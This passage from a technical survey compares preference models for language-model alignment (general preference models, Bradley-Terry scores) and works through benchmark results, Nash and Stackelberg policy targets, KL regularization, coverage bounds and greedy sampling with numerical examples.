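| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

GPM beat the score model by 7.4 points with Gemma-2B, but by only 1.2 when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, mostly because their score model was better. HRC came first in every comparison that included it, but by about a point. On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses, the sampling error in such an average is also about one point. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's results on the 102 prompts with several equally good answers. With Llama 3.1 8B,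 HRC led the other models on these prompts by 74.5% to 73.5%, a difference of one prompt.

The evidence from training language models with these preference models is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 comparisons between GPM and a Bradley-Terry model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPM had the higher raw win rate in all 12. But AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and after adjustment for length, GPM was ahead in only two. In the most extreme case, answers averaged 3,249 tokens with GPM and 1,969 with the Bradley-Terry model.

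When Huang and colleagues used the same training algorithm throughout, preference models based on Gemma-2B led to length-adjusted win rates of 43.0% for HRC and 40.1% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, both came to 40.6%.

The largest reported gain comes from *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a GPM with three pairs of coordinates as the reward in online reinforcement learning. The policy generates eight responses to each prompt. For each pair of coordinates, the method computes each response's average score against the other seven. It then rescales these averages so that no pair of coordinates dominates, and adds them up. A controller changes the weights if training starts to exploit one pair of coordinates at the expense of the others.

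This policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for the same kind of training with a Bradley-Terry reward. The gain depended heavily on how the method used the three parts:

| Version | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 56.5% |
| Without the controller | 52.8% |
| One common rescaling for all three parts | 52.3% |
| One pair of coordinates | 44.2% |
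| Bradley-Terry reward | 41.9% |

Cycles are unlikely to explain the improvement. If a group contains the three responses from the 120-degree example, each beats one of the others by as much as it loses to the third, so all the averages are zero and the method favours none of them. The improvement seems to come from having several measures of quality that training cannot easily exploit all at once. A more direct test of the vector formula would apply the same rescaling and controller to three ordinary scores. Umer and colleagues also caution that they used one starting policy, one preference dataset and an AI judge.

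### Better data instead of a richer class

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the strongest case for staying with scores. It starts with 40 million preference pairs, selects 26 million using a mixture of human and AI checks, and trains eight score models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The best 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks in the paper.

The Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3% across the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judges, averaged 70.4% and 70.8%, about the same as the smallest Skywork model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. These results are from 2025 and the two judges are from 2024, so the ranking will have changed since.

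Improving the data did more than changing the function class. An earlier Skywork score model, with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base and the same 80,000 pairs that Huang and colleagues used, scored 71.8% on RewardBench 2, slightly above HRC's 71.0%. This suggests that details of training matter as much as the cyclic term. The Qwen3-8B version, with the larger dataset and a newer base model, scored 78.2%.

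The Skywork developers also compared several 27-billion-parameter models derived from Gemma 2. Variants with modified losses or architectures had lower average scores than the original Bradley-Terry model, but the developers warn that this may not hold for other model families.

These benchmarks don't show which function class is best for training a policy. The Skywork developers found that raising a model's RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve its results on newer benchmarks. Scoring rules can also put pairwise judges at a disadvantage. *Open Rubric System* (2026) credits a pairwise judge with a win on RewardBench 2 only if it prefers the correct response to every incorrect one in both orders. With three incorrect responses, the judge must choose correctly six times, whereas a score model only has to give the correct response the highest score.

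The Skywork results also don't show how well a pairwise model would do with the same 26 million pairs, because score models helped select them. In the large-scale stage, the developers kept a pair without rechecking it if their best Bradley-Terry model was already confident about it. No score model can agree with every label in a cycle, so this selection may have favoured labels that fit a ranking. If the labels it filtered out were mistakes, the data improved for any model, but if some reflected real preferences, the selection removed information that a pairwise model could have used.

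## From an estimated payoff to a policy

A policy assigns a probability to every response to a prompt, and training a language model changes those probabilities. If one response beats or ties with all the others, the policy can give it probability 1. With cyclic payoffs there may be no such response, as in the running table, so the developer has to decide what counts as a good policy before an algorithm can search for one.

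### Borda and Nash targets

One target is the response with the highest Borda score, which is A if the other two responses are equally likely opponents. Other mixes of opponents can put B or C first, as they can in a Bradley-Terry fit, so the developer has to choose the mix deliberately.

The other common target is the Nash policy, which no opponent beats on average. When three responses form a cycle, the Nash policy plays each one in proportion to the payoff between the other two:

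| Response | Payoff between the other two | Nash probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 22% |
| B | 0.1 | 11% |
| C | 0.6 | 67% |

C gets the largest share because the policy must keep A from having a positive average payoff against it. A gains 0.6 against B and loses only 0.1 against C, so the policy must play C at least six times as often as B. But B gains 0.2 against C and loses 0.6 against A, so the policy can play C at most three times as often as A. The probabilities in the table meet both limits exactly, so every response has an average payoff of zero against the policy.

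Munos and colleagues argue that Nash policies suit a population with diverse tastes. In their example, three equally common types of people have conflicting preferences among three responses, and the Nash policy plays each response a third of the time, while a score-maximising policy always plays the same one. The Nash probabilities match the group sizes because the example is symmetric. In general, a Nash policy ensures that no other policy is preferred to it more than half the time, but it need not play each response in proportion to the number of people who rank it first. In the population behind the running table, 45% of labellers rank A first, 35% rank C first and 20% rank B first, yet the Nash policy plays A only 22% of the time.

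### When one win rate changes

Suppose C's measured win rate against A falls from 0.55 to 0.475. A now beats both other responses, so the Nash policy is A alone, and A's probability rises from 22% to 100%. As C's lead over A shrinks towards zero, the Nash policy moves gradually to 25% A and 75% C. As soon as the lead turns negative, the cycle breaks and the policy jumps to A alone.

Sampling error can cause such a switch. If C's true win rate against A is 0.55 and the developer collects 100 labels on the pair, A wins a majority of them about 13% of the time. Munos and colleagues see an advantage in the Nash policy because it changes smoothly with the mix of people, whereas the highest-scoring response can change abruptly. The Nash policy changes smoothly in their example because the cycle remains under every change they consider.

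A penalty for moving away from a reference policy removes the jump. Write π for the developer's policy, π′ for the opponent's and π_ref for the reference policy, usually the model before preference training. In the KL-regularized game, the developer's average gain is

J(π,π′) = average of g(a,b) − KL(π‖π_ref)/η + KL(π′‖π_ref)/η,

where a comes from π and b from π′. A larger η means a weaker penalty. This game has exactly one Nash policy, and it satisfies

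π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(η·u(a)),

where u(a) is the average payoff of a against π itself. Small changes in the payoffs now cause small changes in the exponents instead of eliminating a response. With a reference policy that plays A, B and C equally often, the probabilities are as follows.

| η | A, B, C when C beats A 55% of the time | A, B, C when C beats A 47.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39%, 28%, 33% | 41%, 28%, 31% |
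| 10 | 41%, 9%, 50% | 64%, 2%, 34% |
| 100 | 24%, 10%, 66% | 99%, 0%, 1% |
| No penalty | 22%, 11%, 67% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

With η = 100, the policy is continuous but still moves almost as far as the unregularized one, because the penalty is too weak.

A strong penalty moves the regularized policy away from the Nash policy of the original game, so an opponent who ignores the penalty can beat it. With the original win rates, the best opponent gains 0.138 on average at η = 1 and 0.023 at η = 10. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object to regularization for this reason in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They show that an algorithm without it, optimistic multiplicative weights, converges quickly to a Nash policy after an initial phase, provided some Nash policy plays every response with positive probability. This solves the computational problem when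 the payoffs are known. With estimated payoffs, the algorithm would converge to the Nash policy of the estimate, which can still jump as the estimate changes.

### From least squares to a regularized Nash policy

In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang and colleagues learn a policy from a fixed set of labels in two steps:

1. Estimate the payoff function by least squares, which gives ĝ.
2. Compute the Nash policy of the KL-regularized game with ĝ in place of the true payoff g.

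The method uses the estimated payoffs directly, without adjusting for uncertainty about particular pairs. The proof that this is safe first shows that small errors in the payoffs change the policy only slightly, and then that a small change in the policy causes an even smaller loss.

Zhang and colleagues allow payoff functions that are not antisymmetric, and handle the two players' policies together. The argument is shorter when g and ĝ are both antisymmetric, because the two players then share one policy. Fix a prompt, let π be the true regularized Nash policy and π̂ the estimated one, and write gπ for the list of every response's average payoff against π. Both policies have the exponential form above, so, up to a constant,

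log π̂ − log π = η(ĝπ̂ − gπ).

Multiply both sides by π̂ − π and add up over the responses. The left side becomes KL(π̂‖π) + KL(π‖π̂), which is at least the square of D, the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. On the right side, split the difference in payoffs:

ĝπ̂ − gπ = ĝ(π̂ − π) + (ĝ − g)π.

The first piece contributes nothing. Multiplied by π̂ − π, it is the payoff of a list of numbers against itself, and antisymmetry makes this zero. The second piece contributes at most η·D·E, where E is the largest error in any response's average payoff against the true Nash policy. So D² ≤ η·D·E, and

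D ≤ η·E.

In the running table, lowering C's win rate against A to 0.475 changes one payoff by 0.15. At η = 1 the bound on D is 0.058, and the actual shift is 0.041. The bound grows in proportion to η, so it places no useful limit on the policy when the penalty is very weak (large η). Any valid bound must be loose there if a small change in payoff can make the policy jump.

The cancellation also means that E involves only pairs in which one response comes from the true Nash policy. Without it, the bound would depend on how ĝ behaves when both responses come from the learned policy, which nobody knows before training.

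Now measure the loss as the most that an opponent could gain against π̂ in the true regularized game. Zhang and colleagues show that the gap between any policy and the best reply to a given opponent is a KL divergence divided by η. Here the opponent is π̂, and playing π̂ against itself gains nothing, so the loss equals the KL divergence from π̂ to the best reply, divided by η. Both of these policies have the exponential form, and their exponents differ by η times the error in the payoffs against π̂. The KL divergence between two such policies is at most half the square of the largest difference in exponents. The error against π̂ is at most E + 2D, because no payoff can be wrong by more than 2, and this is at most (1 + 2η)E. Therefore

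loss ≤ (η/2)·(1 + 2η)²·E².

The loss depends on the square of the payoff error because a regularized policy maximizes a smooth objective, and near the maximum a small change in the policy lowers the objective roughly in proportion to the square of that change. The mean squared error of least squares shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the loss can too.

Computing an exact Nash policy is impractical when there are many responses, so Zhang and colleagues add a self-play version that starts from the reference policy. Each step computes every response's average estimated payoff against the current policy, raises the probability of the responses that do well, and moves the result partway back towards the reference. In the first step, this average payoff is a Borda score with the reference policy as the opponent. Later steps use payoffs against an opponent that has also improved. After T steps, the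 extra loss, summed over both players, is at most 24η/√(T + 1). Guaranteeing an extra loss of at most 0.1 at η = 1 would take about 57,600 steps, although an actual run may need far fewer. The guarantee assumes that the probability of every response can be adjusted freely, which is not true of a neural network.

### Unilateral coverage

Least squares controls the average error over the labelled pairs, but the loss depends on the error over pairs with one side drawn from the Nash policy. Bounding the loss therefore also requires a coverage condition, which relates the second error to the first.

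For any pair of responses, the squared difference between two functions in the class can be divided by their mean squared difference on the labelled data. The largest such ratio, over all choices of the two functions, measures how much larger an error can be on that pair than on the data. When one player follows the true Nash policy, the average of this largest ratio over the resulting pairs depends on the other player's policy. The unilateral coverage coefficient, C_uni, is the highest average that any policy for the other player can produce. Unilateral coverage means that C_uni is finite.

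When each pair has its own free payoff, the ratio for two different responses is one divided by that pair's share of the labels. In the running table with a weak penalty, equal shares give C_uni of about 2.7. If B–C makes up 2% of the labels and the other two pairs split the rest equally, C_uni rises to about 34. B is then the worst deviation, because the Nash policy mostly plays C and the data contain few B–C comparisons. With no B–C labels, C_uni is infinite.

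Given unilateral coverage and realizability, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order

(η + η³)·C_uni·log(|G|/δ)/n.

In the earlier case, a million functions and 50,000 labels gave a bound of 0.0126 on the mean squared error. At η = 1, the inequality for antisymmetric payoffs then limits the loss to 0.057·C_uni. The reference policy loses at most η/2 = 0.5 in the regularized game, so this guarantee is informative only if C_uni is below about 9. At η = 10, the reference policy loses at most 1, and an informative guarantee requires about 1.4 million labels per unit of C_uni.

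When a developer optimises a score, the data only need to cover the best policy, provided the algorithm is cautious about everything else, but games need wider coverage. Suppose every label compares A with B, and A always wins. If a third response, C, loses to both, the Nash policy is A, and if C beats both, it is C. The data are the same in either case, so any policy the algorithm returns is badly wrong in at least one of them. To rule this out, the data have to cover the Nash policy against every other response, because its payoff against itself is zero in every symmetric game and doesn't show whether another response beats it. Qiwen Cui and Simon Du proved in 2022 that this condition, called unilateral coverage, is necessary for learning zero-sum games from a fixed dataset.

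### A cautious estimate

Ye and colleagues studied the same problem in 2024 with a method that explicitly guards against estimation errors. They fit win probabilities by log loss, then keep every function in the class whose predictions on the labelled pairs are close to the fitted ones. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest payoff under the least favourable combination of opponent and function from this set. This keeps it from favouring a response that looks good only because the data contain little information about it, since some function in the set gives that response a low payoff.

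With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in win probability is at most

4·√(2·log(|G|/δ))·√(C/n),

where C is a coverage coefficient much like C_uni. For a million functions and 50,000 labels, this is 0.104·√C. Four times as many labels would halve it, while the bound of Zhang and colleagues would fall to a quarter. The slower rate comes from the proof, which limits the loss by the payoff error itself instead of by its square.

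The newer bound has a faster rate, but it is better than the older one only for some values of η and C. At η = 1, it is about 0.028·C on the scale of win probabilities, which is lower than the older bound of 0.104·√C until C reaches about 13. At η = 10, it is about 14·C, far worse than the older bound, which does not depend on η. Skipping the cautious step is therefore easiest to justify when the penalty is strong, so when η is small. Skipping it also avoids a search over a whole set of payoff functions, which takes a great deal of computation and is rarely feasible with neural networks.

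Ye and colleagues warned that a policy optimised against a plain estimate usually exploits the estimate's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this, because it rules out the worst of these mistakes by assuming that the true function is in the class and that the data cover all deviations from the Nash policy.

### Coverage for language models

Real preference data probably do not meet this condition. Ye and colleagues considered training Gemma-2B-it, one of Google's open models, on answers from the larger Gemma-7B-it. Over 15,000 prompts, the average KL divergence between the two models was 456.4. Since a KL divergence is an average log ratio of probabilities, a typical answer from one model is roughly 10¹⁹⁸ times less likely under the other. They also cite a training run in which the average ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the original model's exceeded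 e²⁵, or about 70 billion. They conclude that the coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic settings.

This conclusion is right for a coefficient based on how likely each exact response is, but C_uni can be smaller. Two models can word the same apology differently, and a payoff network may treat the versions almost identically. If payoffs were a weighted sum of 100 features and the data varied all of them well, C_uni could be in the hundreds even if no two models produced the same sentence. With a divergence of 456.4, the data would not contain the responses the trained model will write, but the payoff estimate may still be accurate for them. A developer can check this by labelling some of the trained model's own responses.

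The penalty can also supply coverage. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a regularized Nash policy makes each response at most e^η times more or less likely than the reference policy does. They work with win probabilities, so their η is twice the η used for payoffs. Labelled pairs drawn from the reference policy therefore cover every policy that matters, up to a factor that depends on η.

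That factor is large. Their theorem for fixed datasets asks for

8η·(e^(2η) + 4η²·e^(8η))·C·log(|G|/δ)/ε

comparisons to bring the loss down to ε, where C is 1 if the pairs come from the reference policy. With a million functions, η = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 16 million comparisons. And a policy can reach a ratio of e²⁵ in such a game only if η is at least 25. The guarantee is thus strongest for policies that barely differ from the reference, and training usually aims for more than that.

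### Collecting labels during training

A developer can avoid relying on old data by collecting labels on the current policy's responses. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that does this with two policies. In each round, the main policy is the Nash policy of the current payoff estimate. The second policy, the "enhancer", is chosen to produce responses whose payoffs against the main policy are most uncertain. Labellers then compare responses from the two policies.

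The language-model experiments use a rough substitute. The main policy trains by self-play, and the enhancer samples four responses from the main policy and keeps the winner of a small tournament among them. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, three rounds of this produced a model that beat the best one trained on fixed data in 78% of comparisons and had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (17.7% against 9.4%). The 78% figure was judged by the same preference model that supplied the training labels. The online version also used more labels, so the gain does not come from fresh responses alone.

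Wu and colleagues drop the enhancer. Their greedy sampling repeats four steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Have a labeller compare them.
3. Refit the win probabilities to all labels so far, by log loss.
4. Make the Nash policy of the new estimate the current policy.

In most bandit problems, always acting on the current estimate is risky, because the algorithm may never again try an option whose payoff it underestimated. Here the penalty keeps each response's probability at or above e^(−η) times its probability under the reference policy, so the algorithm continues to sample underestimated responses and eventually corrects its estimates.

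The regret, or total loss over T rounds, grows like log T instead of the √T implied by Ye and colleagues. Going from 50,000 rounds to 5 million multiplies √T by 10 and log T by 1.4. The bound also contains a factor exponential in η and depends on the eluder dimension of the function class, which is roughly how many times a learner that has fitted all the earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one. This dimension can be very large for flexible classes such as neural networks.

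Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension without changing the algorithm. The loss in one round is at most 2η·e^η times the mean squared error of the estimate on pairs drawn from the current and reference policies. Earlier rounds used slightly different policies, but all of them stay close to the reference, so probabilities under the current policy are at most e^(2η) times those under any earlier one. The average error over all past rounds therefore limits the current error. After t rounds this average is of order 1/t, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives log T. The complete bound is of order

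η·e^(3η)·log T·log(|G|T/δ),

which is closer to the square of log T because T appears twice.

They also work out the full η factor in the earlier proof, η·e^(3η) + η³·e^(9η). At η = 1 this is about 8,100, while the factor in their own bound is 20. Both factors grow so quickly with η that deliberate exploration has the smaller bound once the penalty is weak. For an algorithm that seeks out uncertain responses, they prove a bound proportional to η times the eluder dimension, with no exponential factor. Over 50,000 rounds, ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the smaller bound at η = 1 if the eluder dimension exceeds about 220, and at η = 2 only if it exceeds about 4,400.

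Two small simulations, neither involving a language model, are loosely consistent with this. Wang and colleagues tested the case where the algorithm sees numerical rewards instead of comparisons, with three prompts, three responses and values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than exploration at small and moderate η, but higher regret at large η. Wu and colleagues used comparisons among six responses at η = 1 and found greedy sampling slightly worse than versions with extra exploration.

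*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) explains why greedy methods seem to learn faster in practice than log T suggests. Regret in the regularized game counts every small error in the policy's probabilities. If regret counts only whether the fitted score ranks the best response first, the total stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. With a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of labels. The main theorems assume the Bradley-Terry model and that the best response leads by at least some fixed margin in every candidate function. There is no best response when preferences form a cycle like the one in the running table.

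These methods for comparisons all fit their estimates by log loss. Only Zhang and colleagues use least squares on payoffs, though Wang and colleagues use it for numerical rewards. The choice probably matters little for the rates, because the greedy proof requires only that the fit limit the total squared error of the predicted win probabilities. Least squares does this too, even when the algorithm chooses the pairs as it goes.

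### Objections to Nash policies, and two alternatives

Nash policies are usually random when no response beats all the others. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where users need consistent answers. In the running table, one user in nine would get B, which loses to A 80% of the time. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the Nash policy is chosen to do well against the worst possible opponent, which seems needlessly pessimistic for a chatbot whose users are not trying to beat it. The usual defence is that the Nash policy is safe against every opponent, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right one, as the Borda score requires.

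Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with a sequential Stackelberg game. A Leader answers the prompt, and a Follower sees the answer and tries to improve on it. The Leader should therefore choose the response that loses least to its strongest rival. In the running table, A's worst payoff is −0.1, C's is −0.2 and B's is −0.6, so the Leader always plays A. The Follower replies to A with C, to C with B and to B with A.

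The Follower is useful when a user can ask for another try. Suppose three equally large groups have the rankings of the Condorcet paradox, and a user wants their own favourite. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include it 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. The Leader's answer and one revision by the Follower include it 67% of the time. A second revision raises this to 100%, because the user has then seen all three answers.

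They trained a model with half a billion parameters this way and compared it with one trained towards a Nash policy, using the preference model from training as the judge. The Leader's answers tied with the Nash model's, and the Follower's revisions won 59% of the time, though they required generating a second answer. Revising its own answers did not help the Nash model, whose revisions beat its first attempts only 49% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, revision raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 35.0% to 44.6%, but accuracy on a test of following exact instructions fell from 71.7% to 61.9%.

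Koriyama and Liang drop the opponent. Their method moves from a current response a to a new response b with probability proportional to π_ref(b)·exp(η·g(b,a)), so it favours responses that beat the current one. Repeating the move produces a Markov chain, and the target policy is the long-run share of time the chain spends on each response.

They prove that the chain and the regularized Nash policy nearly coincide when preferences are close to transitive, or more exactly when a difference of scores almost reproduces the payoffs multiplied by η. They compare the chain with a simple form of self-play that replies to the previous policy at every step. In both methods the first step matches, to a first approximation, a policy that scores each response by its average payoff against the reference, and the second step adds most of the correction for non-transitivity. The running table at η = 1 shows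 the pattern:

| | Self-play: A, B, C | Markov chain: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 39.1%, 28.9%, 32.0% | 38.9%, 29.1%, 32.0% |
| After two steps | 38.7%, 28.3%, 33.0% | 38.5%, 28.5%, 33.0% |
| In the limit | 38.6%, 28.5%, 33.0% | 38.3%, 28.7%, 33.0% |

The two no longer agree when the penalty is weaker. At η = 10, the regularized Nash policy plays B 9% of the time, while the Markov chain plays it 28%. The chain keeps cycling from A to C to B and back to A. It visits B often because it usually moves to B from C, even though A beats B four times out of five.
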